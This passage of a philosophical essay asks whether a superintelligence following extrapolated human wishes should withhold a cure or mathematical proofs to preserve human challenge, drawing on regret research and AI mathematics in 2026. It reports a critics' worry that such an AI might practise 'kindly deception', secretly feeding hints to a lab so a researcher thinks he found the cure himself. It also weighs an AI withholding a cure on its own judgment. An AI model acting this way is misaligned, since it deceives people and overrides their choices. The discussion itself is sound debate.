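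In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests taking small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. People would begin with obvious improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction, and leave harder choices to the somewhat wiser people who result. Carlsmith thinks this version is reasonable. Christiano warns that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, since a person has conflicting desires and an early step can change the balance between them.

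Some indeterminacy may also be tolerable. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves want to eat as many bricks as they can, so he can be fairly sure that eating bricks would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. The patient's wish for the cure may be nearly as stable. It seems likely to survive most orders and most moderate strengths, whereas the researcher's wish to keep his problem changes with small adjustments. Indeterminacy therefore weakens the case for restraint more than the case for relief.

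Yudkowsky thought different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable results, or might all lead to the same one. If there are several results and each is best by its own standard, he writes, "okay. Whatever", provided people end up somewhere nice to live. That attitude is sensible if the results differ over background rules or styles of art, but the patient would be unwise to share it if her survival depends on which definition is used.

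Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over you unless you grant it. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might be a kind of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. Likewise, the patient could learn that a vastly improved version of her would prefer to wait, and still choose not to. It is less certain whether CEV would let her. Yudkowsky writes that "if we scream, the rules change", and that they change now if we would predictably scream later. But he also allows a person's later judgement to outweigh her present decision, so someone would have to decide whether her present or her later objection counts.

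### Recent objections to a single extrapolated will

Several recent papers argue that AI developers should not aim at an idealized human will. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticise the view, which they trace partly to Yudkowsky, that people share some deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and disagree only because they misunderstand one another. They think that societies contain much conflict that no argument will remove, and that people can live together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They suspect that aiming at a common objective may inevitably involve one group imposing its values on others. The researcher and the patient fit this account well, since they may understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

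Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, like the idea of looking past people's present preferences but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Its test of a right answer is still what humanity would want, so nobody can apply it without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose that AI systems should instead aim at competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which developers can check today. Their main worry about CEV is that an AI following it might conclude that idealized people would approve of some kindly deception, and then deceive people. In the cure case, a machine could feed hints to the researcher's laboratory so that he believed he had found the cure himself. The patient would be saved and the researcher would be happy. CEV might permit or forbid this, depending on how much idealized people would care about real discovery, but Kazeev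 and Phan would forbid it either way. Their limits don't determine whose goal the machine should serve when the patient asks for the cure and the researcher asks it to wait.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI should help people flourish without imposing any one idealized conception of the good life. It distinguishes guidance a person has agreed to from goals somebody else defines for her. One user may want a system that just follows instructions, and another may authorise a system to hold her to her long-term aims. Under this approach, the labourer could ask a machine to make him practise the cello, and the researcher could ask it never to mention his disease. Neither would need a theory of his idealized self. But a user's settings can't determine whether the cure exists for everyone else.

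Defenders of CEV have a good reply to much of this criticism. CEV is supposed to act only where extrapolated wishes agree, so if Leibo and colleagues are right that deep conflicts would remain after reflection, it should mostly leave those conflicts alone. Yudkowsky adds that when a person's or humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young system should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

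The reply doesn't fully remove the worry about imposition, because Yudkowsky's standard of agreement is well short of unanimity. He rejects a starting procedure that gives every individual their own wish, partly because infants taken alone might not want to grow into human adults, and he asks critics whether they are sure they don't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". Most parents would agree with him about infants, but a contemplative in the 5% minority on some question about effort or ease might worry more about being overruled.

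A deeper difficulty is that agreement also depends on the extrapolation. People who grow up together for centuries may persuade one another to agree about challenge, while a shorter process would have left them divided. So the designer's choices about order and strength affect both what people turn out to want and whether the machine finds enough agreement to act. One could reduce this problem by running many reasonable versions of the procedure and acting only on wishes that appear in nearly all of them. Yudkowsky makes a similar suggestion, that CEV might survey the possible starting definitions to see whether one stands out. The patient's wish for the cure would have a good chance of passing this test. A general wish to have problems left alone might pass too, but nobody knows yet. It would have to appear both in versions that inform people by film and in versions that use diaries.

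## What regret, experience and effort show about the direction of reflection

Nobody has observed an idealized self, but real people change in ways that resemble parts of full reflection. They grow older and look back on their choices. They learn what hard work feels like, and a few get enough money to give it up. Some spend a weekend studying a question with strangers before answering it. If knowledge and experience generally drew people towards challenge, or away from it, their answers should show some sign of this.

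### What people would undo

Looking back is a little like knowing more, since a woman of sixty knows how her choices at twenty turned out. Psychologists have asked people about their regrets and about what Oishi and Westgate call the psychologically rich life, which is fairly close to a life of challenge. Westgate says in Mainstreet Daily News, a local news site in Florida, that it includes "experiences that challenge you".

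Oishi and his colleagues asked 3,728 people in nine countries to choose one of three lives: happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. According to Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*, between 50% and 70% in each country chose the happy life and between 14% and 39% the meaningful one. The psychologically rich life came last, with between 7% (Singapore) and 17% (Germany) choosing it. In a second study, the researchers asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. This time, 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans chose "psychologically richer".

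Richness seems to matter more to people when they look back than when they choose an ideal. In Korea, the share favoring richness more than doubled from the 16% that Quartz's *What does a good life look like* gives for the first study. A defender of restraint could say that experience had taught these people what they were missing.

But the two questions are too different to support that conclusion, because the first was about a whole life and the second was about changing one event. Someone may want a happy life above all and still think that going to university would mainly have made hers more interesting, which is roughly what one American said. Also, with three answers to choose from, people who picked at random would choose "richer" a third of the time, so 28% is slightly below chance and 35% slightly above it. Oishi and Westgate (2022), in *A psychologically rich life*, give the share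 as "approximately a third", though pooling the two samples gives 30%. Oishi (2025), in *10 lessons of psychological richness*, describes a roughly even split among the three answers. People might split evenly because they miss all three equally, or because they find it hard to say what a different past would have been like.

Psychological richness also covers more than challenge. Young (2021), in *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"*, reports that students who studied abroad came back with higher richness scores than those who stayed on campus. Travel can be demanding, but much of it is just new. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life, and a Psychologically Rich Life*, found that grief, passion and delight were among the most consistent predictors of a rich life. By that measure, a serious illness in the family could make a life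 richer, but hardly anyone would see that as a reason to withhold a cure.

Quartz reports that in the first study, the rich life was no more popular in wealthier countries than elsewhere. Nine countries are too few to settle the matter, but this result doesn't support the idea from the Gallup poll that people turn to excitement once they feel secure. Nor does it support the prediction that a superintelligence would make people more adventurous by making them safe.

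### Regrets about the ideal self

Davidai and Gilovich (2018), in *The ideal road not taken*, divided regrets in another way, into those about falling short of the ideal self, the person one hoped to become, and those about falling short of the "ought" self, who meets every duty and obligation. In six studies, people's most enduring regrets were more often about the ideal self. Bottom Line, a consumer newsletter, reports that the studies had 450 participants in total and that nearly three-quarters of regrets were about the ideal self.

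This resembles CEV's third operation, which makes people more like the people they wished they were. It also seems to favour the researcher, because if people dwell longest on what they failed to become, a machine that ended his project might leave him with a lifelong regret.

Davidai and Gilovich offer an explanation that weakens this argument. People are quicker to act on a neglected duty than on a neglected dream, so the dreams are what they still regret years later. Quartz's *A new study on the psychology of persistent regrets* gives the example of missing someone's birthday, which makes you feel guilty enough to deal with it. A regret can therefore last because nobody acted on it, rather than because it was more serious. Some neglected duties also can't be repaired. If the researcher asked the machine to wait and then met the patient's children, he could not make up for the delay as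 he could for a missed birthday.

An ideal self need not be ambitious, either. The labourer may have hoped to become a father who was home for supper. Davidai and Gilovich found that people mind falling short of their hopes, but we would need a list of those hopes to know how many were about doing something difficult.

*What we regret most . . . and why* combines 11 rankings of regrets and puts education first, followed by career, romance, parenting, the self and leisure. Regrets about education and career are at least partly about challenge. But in a telephone survey of 370 American adults, described by Medical Xpress, 44% of women and 19% of men reported a regret about romance. Family regrets were also common, and a machine that provided cures would not resolve either kind.

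Education may rank first among regrets for a reason unrelated to its importance. The work on rankings found that people feel more regret where they think they had more opportunity, and an adult can nearly always imagine having gone back to school. If that is right, regret does not reveal losses that nobody could have avoided. A mathematician born after a machine had solved every famous problem might never regret failing to solve one, because she never had the chance. Defenders of restraint could reasonably say that she had still lost something. Similarly, a patient who never hears that a cure exists will not regret going without it.

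### The road not taken

Many believe that people end up regretting what they didn't do more than what they did. If so, people might advise their younger selves to take on more. Much of the evidence comes from studies in the 1990s by Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, one of which had only 32 participants. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated it with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Each visitor wrote on a card one action and one failure to act that they regretted, either from the last few days or from their whole life, and hung the card on a peg to show which they regretted more.

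| Who answered | Recent regrets: action | Recent regrets: inaction | Lifetime regrets: action | Lifetime regrets: inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 people in Ithaca, New York | 53% | 47% | 16% | 84% |
| 2,600 museum visitors | 58% | 42% | 51% | 49% |

In both studies, people were more likely to regret inaction over a lifetime than over a few days. But while an overwhelming majority in the small study regretted inaction over a lifetime, the large study found an even split. Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication, and suggest the difference arose because many of the visitors were young and had not had time to accumulate such regrets.

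They also list two reasons why failures to act come to hurt more. People romanticize what would have happened if they had acted, and the worries that held them back later seem less convincing. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* describes a 2022 study that likewise traces regret to overestimating the alternative. For example, a man who turned down a polar expedition at thirty remembers at seventy that he stayed at home, but he may have forgotten how thin the ice was.

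Regret differs seriously from extrapolation because an ideal adviser is supposed to know both lives, whereas someone with a regret knows one and imagines the other. As time passes, she gains some information and loses some. If she had a more accurate picture of the life she didn't choose, she might be quite content with the one she did.

### Regretting work

Other research suggests that people favour leisure in hindsight. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, studied choices between virtue and indulgence, such as work and pleasure. In one experiment, which Live Science's *No Regrets* describes, they asked 31 travellers at La Guardia Airport and 32 visitors to a city park to recall choosing one or the other. People were more likely to regret choosing enjoyment when the choice was from the previous week. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* reports that more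 people regretted choosing work when the choice was more than five years old.

Students showed the same change over a much shorter time. They thought they had relaxed too much during their most recent winter break, but had studied and worked too much during the one a year earlier. Kivetz and Keinan also asked alumni about a winter break 40 years before. According to Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, the longer ago the break was, the more likely people were to regret not enjoying themselves. The explanation is that guilt about indulgence is sharp but fades, while the feeling of having missed out grows.

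If distance in time is a kind of reflection, this is evidence that reflection moves people away from work. It fits Gallup's finding that older people have a greater preference for calm, though the poll could not separate age from generation. But people may be no wiser after forty years. An alumnus with no exam in January can wish he had gone skiing without having to imagine failing the exam. Also, the pleasures he missed were things like travel and shopping, which the contemplative would hardly call rest.

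These results conflict less with Davidai and Gilovich's than they first appear to. Someone can regret both never learning the cello and spending weekends at the office. In both cases, she wishes she had done less of what was expected of her and more of what she wanted. Kivetz and Keinan compared duty with pleasure, and Davidai and Gilovich compared duties with hopes, so neither compared a freely chosen challenge with a quiet life.

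Even between work and pleasure, reflection may not push everyone the same way. *Future-present relationship insensitivity* (Wei, 2023) reports six experiments in which people chose too much immediate joy when the future mattered more and too little when the present mattered more. Pushing them the other way in each case made them happier overall. The labourer might therefore need to be told to rest more, and his idle cousin to rest less.

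Most of this research comes from the United States. Breugelmans, Zeelenberg and colleagues, in *Generality and cultural variation in the experience of regret*, compared 553 people in the United States, the Netherlands, Israel and Taiwan. They found that regret had much the same emotional components in all four countries, but its frequency and intensity varied by country. People who share a capacity for regret could still regret very different things.

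### How effort feels

Perhaps people would want less challenge if they paid closer attention to how effort feels while it lasts. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants in 29 countries. The participants carried out 358 tasks, ranging from thousands of repetitive computer trials to robot-assisted surgery by trainees. After each task, they used NASA's workload questionnaire to rate, among other things, how hard they had to work and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they were.

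Tasks that took more effort were also more frustrating. The main estimate was 0.85, so a task scoring 10 points higher for effort on a 100-point scale scored about 8.5 points higher for frustration. Of the 15 features of tasks and participants tested, only geography made a significant difference to this link, which was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, but still clear. It made no significant difference whether participants had a university education, whether they could decide how to proceed, or whether the task had real consequences. No tasks came from Africa, and only two came from South America.

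This gives some support to rest. It also fits poorly with Rawls's expectation that people enjoy using trained abilities, because effort was about as frustrating for people whose skills fitted the task, such as fighter pilots in a flight simulator, as for people with no relevant training. Rawls could answer that he was comparing whole activities. A chess player may prefer chess to draughts even if she hates the parts of a game when she is losing.

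David and colleagues similarly think people play chess because the pleasures of winning and improving outweigh the strain of mental effort. On this account, people who love hard problems may also find the strain unpleasant, but value the rewards more or get them more often. This matters because a superintelligence could remove the strain while keeping some of the rewards, though others, such as knowing that you solved a problem yourself, may require some strain.

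The meta-analysis also compares average ratings, each from one group for one task. If a tenth of a group enjoyed the hardest tasks and the rest disliked them, the average would still show hard tasks as unpleasant. The researcher in the cure case could be in that tenth. None of this counts against Bradford's account of achievement, which doesn't depend on enjoyment.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the NASA item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people are thinking. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people started on their own initiative, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort feels less unpleasant. David and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that choice and feedback made no difference, but choosing a route in a driving simulator is very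 different from choosing a life's work.

Two smaller studies partly support the critics. In *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue*, people reported more frustration and, on a separate scale, more mental effort when their motivation was low. So a task can seem hard and frustrating because people don't want to do it. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people repeatedly rated their effort and discomfort during a memory task. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Discomfort predicted whether people would be willing to repeat the task, but effort did not, so people may be put off by the discomfort of a task without minding the effort.

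How much any of this resembles extrapolation depends on whether people already know how effort feels, and most adults know it very well. The researcher already knows that his work is often frustrating, and he wants to keep it anyway.

### Loving what one has made

In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola pointed out that people avoid effort but also value things more because of it. The best-known example is the IKEA effect, named after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) had some people assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box already assembled. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep their box, compared with 48 cents for the others.

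In another experiment, beginners folded paper cranes and frogs. They offered 23 cents for their own models, while people who had not made them offered 5 cents. People who had made none of the models offered 27 cents for ones folded by experts, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work.

These results point towards challenge, since making something gave people more to be pleased with. But the participants did the work because a researcher asked them to, not because they chose the challenge, and only then did it affect how much they would pay for the result. The beginners also seem to have been somewhat mistaken about their frogs, and a procedure that gives people accurate beliefs might remove the part of their attachment that came from the mistake.

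People may also need to finish a task before their effort makes them value the result more. When Norton and his colleagues stopped some builders before the last steps, those builders offered less than half as much for their boxes as builders who finished. In a thirty-year search for a cure, many researchers would not finish, because they would retire or die before anyone succeeded. Most of the others would be on teams that came second.

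One explanation for the IKEA effect is that people justify the unpleasant things they did to reach a goal by inferring that the goal must have been worth it. David and colleagues note that this fits easily with their own finding, because effort can feel bad at the time and still make people value its results. If this explanation is right, the satisfaction people report afterwards is poor evidence that they were right to make the effort. The satisfaction may still be real, which matters if the question is how well a life has gone.

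People might also learn to like effort itself. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times for a reward, while another five had to do it only once. The first group later worked harder at pressing a lever. Studies with people have found similar effects, though most of this research measured behaviour rather than enjoyment. If rewards make effort attractive, what people would want after growing up farther together depends on what their world rewards. Children who got everything from a machine might never learn to like effort, while children whose parents made them earn things might think life without it was pointless. Each group would probably attribute the other's view to an odd upbringing.

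### When people no longer need to work

Lottery winners come closer to the labourer's situation, because they lose some of their need to earn while their lives otherwise stay mostly the same. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish winners with other players who had the same chance of winning, so that luck decided how much each person won. Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less each year, a small part of a Swedish salary. The drop came at once, lasted for years and was much the same for people of different ages and levels of education.

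An earlier survey of 117 American lottery winners by Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) also found that most, about 85%, had kept working in some form. Winners who said work was central to their lives were more likely to continue, and those with bigger prizes were more likely to stop.

So most people who can afford to work less do so, but few stop altogether. A labourer who won a moderate prize might cut his overtime and keep his job. Mikhail Golosov, Michael Graber and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger response in American tax records than in Sweden, with an extra dollar of unearned income in a year reducing earnings by about 50 cents. The two countries differ in their taxes and the size of their prizes, among other things. Some Swedish winners may also have kept working because they needed the income, since a million kronor would not support someone for long if they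 stopped working at forty.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with smaller effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health. This counts against the fear that people do badly when life gets easier, though the winners may have stayed well partly because most of them still had jobs.

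A lottery win removes the financial pressure to work, but a superintelligence could also remove the need for the work itself. If a bus driver wins a million kronor and goes back to his job, passengers still need him and nobody thinks he is pretending. If a superintelligence drove the buses, he could have the money and the free time but not the job as it was. Winners who keep working may like challenge, but they may just as easily like the company or feel uneasy about living on luck, and economists cannot tell which from tax records. Winning also doesn't make people wiser, so winners' choices are evidence of what people do without financial pressure, but only indirect evidence of what they would want after reflection.

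### A weekend of reflection

The deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is probably the closest thing to a small public trial of extrapolation. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and then invite them to spend a weekend together. The participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree. Then they answer the same survey again. In CEV's terms, they now know more and have thought longer, and their roughly three days together are a brief version of growing up together.

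People's opinions can change a lot in that time. Texas electricity companies held eight such polls in the late 1990s, and the share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from about half to over four-fifths. Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues (2021) described a weekend in 2019 at which more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many proposals, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less.

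The best-known poll to touch on relief from hardship was a 2003 poll on American foreign policy. Many participants arrived believing that foreign aid took a large share of the federal budget. When they learned that the share was about one percent or less, support for increasing aid rose. Reflection moved these people towards help by correcting a false belief, as with Fred and the boxes, but the researcher in the cure case has no such belief to correct.

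Deliberative polls have also covered AI. In 2023, Meta and a Stanford laboratory that Fishkin directs brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should give advice and how much they should behave like humans. Nobody seems to have held a deliberative poll on whether a capable machine should leave some problems to people.

Such a study would not be very hard to run. A random sample of people could spend a weekend hearing from patients, scientists who had lost projects to AI and people who had given up demanding careers, and could say before and after what they wanted a machine to leave alone. But somebody would have to write the briefing materials, and choosing between the patient's film and the scientist's diary would be as difficult as it was for an ideal adviser. Participants might also move towards the views of the most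 fluent people in the room, or towards what they thought the organizers wanted. And they would be judging a public policy, and people are often more generous in doing that than in running their own lives.

### Who gets to look back

People who speak warmly of a hard struggle have usually come through it. Suppose that 100 people attempt something hard and 60 succeed. If 80% of those who succeed and 20% of those who fail are glad they tried, then 56 of the 100 are glad. Someone who interviewed only the successful would report 80%, and when failure is fatal, there is no one else to interview.

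This matters most for the evidence from regret. Kivetz and Keinan's strongest result came from alumni looking back over 40 years, and Davidai and Gilovich studied the regrets that people carry longest. The patient has five years to live. If she waits, she will not reach seventy, so she cannot look back at that age and find out whether she is glad she waited.

Nearly everyone in these studies was also talking about their own life. The researcher may truthfully say at eighty that his years working on the disease were his best. That is a good reason to let the next young scientist choose a hard problem, but a much weaker reason to preserve the problem if that means leaving people ill. Few people who value a hardship of their own try to arrange the same for others. A cancer survivor may say that the illness taught her what mattered and still take her daughter to the doctor the day they find a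 lump.

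## What follows if reflective people still want different things

Suppose extrapolation works well and the four people in the cure case still disagree. The patient wants the cure now, the researcher wants to go on looking for it, the labourer wants shorter hours, and the contemplative wants the machine to keep quiet. A superintelligence then needs a rule for choosing among their wishes, or a way to give each of them what they want.

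### How CEV weighs opposing wishes

When judging whether people's wishes cohere, Yudkowsky gives agreement more weight if people feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind their wish, and gives opposition less weight if the opponents contradict themselves. He therefore thinks a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled wish of 60%.

He gives no formula, so this example uses invented numbers. Out of every 100 people, 60 mildly like the idea of humanity finding its own cures but would complain if they fell ill and the machine did nothing. Another 10 have the disease or love someone who has it, and they want the cure now. The other 30 don't mind. A group's weight is its size times the strength of its wish times the clarity of that wish, where a clarity of 1 means the wish doesn't contradict itself.

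| Wish | People | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let people find the cure | 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Release the cure now | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| No preference | 30 | 0 | – | 0 |

The ten people win by 20 points. They would lose by 10 if the majority's wish were perfectly clear, and tie if their own wish had a strength of 3 instead of 5.

So a lot depends on measuring how strongly people want things, and there is no agreed way to compare this between two people. One method would give everybody a hundred points to divide among all the things they want. The patient might give ninety to staying alive. The researcher, who also cares about his family and wants to travel, might give thirty to his problem. Without some such limit, people who feel strongly about everything would outweigh calm people, such as the contemplative, on every question.

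Weighing wishes by their strength also gives more influence to people who care intensely about how others live. One safeguard would be to count a wish about another person's life only if it comes from concern for her or if she agrees to it. The researcher's wish that the patient wait meets neither condition. But a mathematician's wish that nobody else ask a machine for a proof might not meet either one, which would weaken the case for restraint well beyond medicine.

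### Doing nothing or imposing a cost

Yudkowsky also wanted CEV to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

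In the case of the cure, suppose the machine needs a lead of 25 points to make something happen but only 10 to prevent something (these thresholds are also invented). The people who want the cure released have a lead of 20. If releasing it counts as making something happen, their lead is too small and the machine does not release it. If releasing it counts as preventing deaths, their lead is large enough and the machine releases it. The outcome depends on how the machine's choice is described, even though people want the same things in both cases.

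If the machine had released the cure last year, taking it off pharmacy shelves now would impose something on patients and would need very wide agreement. A defender of restraint could say that never releasing it is different, because the right baseline is the world without the machine, in which the patient dies and the machine has done nothing to her. But then her life would depend on whether the machine happened to act before anyone raised the question, which would be strange. People could perhaps choose the baseline themselves, since Yudkowsky wants their wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", but the patient and the researcher would have good reasons to choose different ones.

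When people's future wishes are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants coherent extrapolated volition to leave options open and wait for them to decide. Like Rawls's principle of postponement, this favours holding back a proof, which can be released later, but releasing a cure now, because people who die waiting have no options left. The labourer's case is easier than either because the help can be undone. A machine could do half his work for a year, and he could take it back if he missed it.

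None of these rules is a firm part of the proposal. Yudkowsky took them out of the starting design before he finished the paper because he worried that a system which always needed compromise would have too much inertia, and that people could never make large improvements on the programmers' first attempt. He also points out that compromise is very hard to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it. He left room for the rules to return if they caused no such trouble. Until then, neither people who love challenge nor patients can count on an easy veto.

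### Help for those who ask

The obvious compromise is to help everyone who asks and leave everyone else alone. The patient asks for the cure, the labourer for a shorter week, and the researcher and the contemplative for nothing. Chess players already do roughly this. A phone can find better moves than the world champion, but most players don't use one during a game, and tournaments forbid it.

Having help available can still make people less motivated to try. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who used to be very motivated but, now that models can do everything with a prompt, doesn't "feel like putting in any effort at all". Tasmin Chu, in *Mathematicians need to act*, expects the same on a larger scale. She thinks that if an oracle could correctly answer any mathematical question, people would understand less mathematics and talk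 about it less. These are one student's remark and one writer's prediction, and they are in some tension with Anthropic's interviews with skilled tradespeople, many of whom had learned from AI and few of whom had seen anyone's thinking decline.

Yudkowsky's essay "Devil's Offers" (2008) takes up the wider problem through John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. The novel's society forbids nothing peaceful and has machines that can supply almost any temptation, so one lapse in a very long life could ruin someone for good. Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence is helping people when it offers them dangers they would never have met on their own.

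An answer to a research problem is a much milder temptation, but the researcher has to refuse it every day for thirty years and give in only once. If his chance of asking on any one day is *p*, his chance of asking at some point in *n* days is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in ten thousand and *n* at about 11,000, this comes to two in three. He could protect himself by telling the machine to wait a month before giving him any answer he requests. That would guard against a passing impulse but not a real change of mind, and the machine would have to exempt patients from the delay.

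The philosopher Gerald Dworkin also argued, in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), that extra options can leave people worse off even when they choose sensibly. Choosing takes time and effort, and a person who has a choice is responsible for it, so others can blame her for what she picked and press her to pick something else. Nobody could blame the researcher for being slow if no machine could find the cure, but once he could have it by asking, every patient's family could demand to know why he hadn't asked. He might reasonably wish he had never had the option, even though the families' question would be fair.

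For mathematicians, this pressure is financial. Chu has a strategy for proving a result, and she thinks another person would need three to six months to write up the proof. She estimates that a leading AI model could do it for about $200. She can decline the machine's help, but whoever pays her salary may eventually compare the cost of those months of work with $200.

### One answer for everybody

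Giving help on request works best when helping one person doesn't take the challenge away from others. If the labourer asks a machine to build his boat, his neighbour can still build one by hand. But if someone asks for the proof of a theorem and publishes it, they settle the question for everyone.

Suppose a thousand people care about the same open problem, and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of asking for help on any given day. One person would typically hold out for decades, but there is an even chance that at least one of the thousand asks within a week. When a problem is shared, helping those who ask therefore soon means helping everyone, including those who strongly preferred to go without it.

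The machine could answer privately and swear people to secrecy, but mathematicians would probably hate that. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation to Cardano only under oath, and he fears that AI will revive such secrecy by giving mathematicians a reason to guard their work. Secrecy might also fail to preserve the challenge for everyone else, because a rumour that somebody had the answer would change how it felt to look for it.

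After a proof is published, people can still try to understand it, find a simpler one or see what else follows. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that answers are neither its goal nor its main value. If that is right, a machine's proof takes away less than it seems to. But many people enter mathematics to solve problems, and someone who has spent ten years on a question may find little comfort in being able to study the solution.

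### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had to face this in 2026. By the end of the summer, AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and had proved that nonsofic groups exist, settling a well-known question in group theory. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to Gamburd, some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It is 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of computer-checked code.

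OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, reported that the same model had resolved more than a hundred other long-standing problems. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers released in October came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

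Several people were in the same position as the researcher in the cure case. Twelve hours before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster described a year's work on the problem with Levent Alpöge, some of it with machine help. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building similar breakdowns for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. Córdoba says they don't use AI and that "ours is pencil and paper". They could choose to work without AI, but that could not keep the prize problem open for them or anyone else. Gamburd writes that the machine assembled its strategy from a human research programme, so people who never asked for help may have made the answer easier to find.

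De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote Buckmaster calling it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" as people say of chess and Go. The comparison is too optimistic for someone who wants a challenge. People could still play new games of chess after Kasparov lost, but once the Navier–Stokes problem is solved, nobody can make it an open problem again.

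Most of the 4,000 problems still seem to be unsolved, and people can always invent more. Tao (2026) argues that this may not help much, because mathematicians can run short of good problems while endless bad ones remain. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, for example, but working it out would teach nobody much. He thinks promising problems are now scarce and that people can no longer tell which ones AI will leave unsolved, partly because companies don't disclose their failures.

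### What mathematicians asked for

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes mathematicians as sharply divided, with total opposition at one end and enthusiasm for mathematics without human involvement at the other.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University was among those who welcomed AI. On a July panel transcribed in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), he said he hoped for a golden age. What he liked most about the AI solution to the unit distance problem was that human mathematicians used its ideas a week later to settle a seemingly unrelated question. He spoke six weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, but Avigad, writing after it in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), still found the tone of mathematicians' blog posts "generally positive and encouraging". Avigad works on computer-checked proof, so his own part of the subject is growing.

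Many more wanted AI on certain conditions. The University of Edinburgh says the Leiden Declaration, which has 4,443 names on one list of signatories, does not call for a ban. In late October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry, provided people keep control of the direction of mathematics. The report also gives priority to students and young researchers.

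The most detailed requests came from AGMAI, an advisory group of nine leading mathematicians. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external board, and they set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies solve problems anyway, the group wants them to publish the results as soon as possible, with readable proofs, the prompts, the cost and a count of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also wants companies to fund the work of understanding the proofs without directing it.

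When AGMAI asked for these replies, OpenAI had announced that it had many results but had not yet given the details. A clear plurality supported recommendations that included prompt release. This suggests that many mathematicians would rather see an answer than know that somebody is withholding it. Perhaps they were curious, or perhaps they did not want to spend five years on a question that a company had already settled. AGMAI would have preferred that the company had not tried to solve the problems at all. A superintelligence might find that kind of restraint difficult, since there may be little difference between a problem it has solved and one it could solve in a second.

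Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, refuses AI altogether. He thinks solutions matter less to mathematicians than the act of solving, just as an athlete's job is more to play well than to win. As evidence, he points out that mathematicians are invited to talk about their latest result, however unimportant. By late September, about 700 people had joined the Association for Human Mathematics, which grew out of his essay. Chu wants mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies for the foreseeable future, and *News, rumors, gossip* quotes her call for a moratorium on asking AI to prove new theorems.

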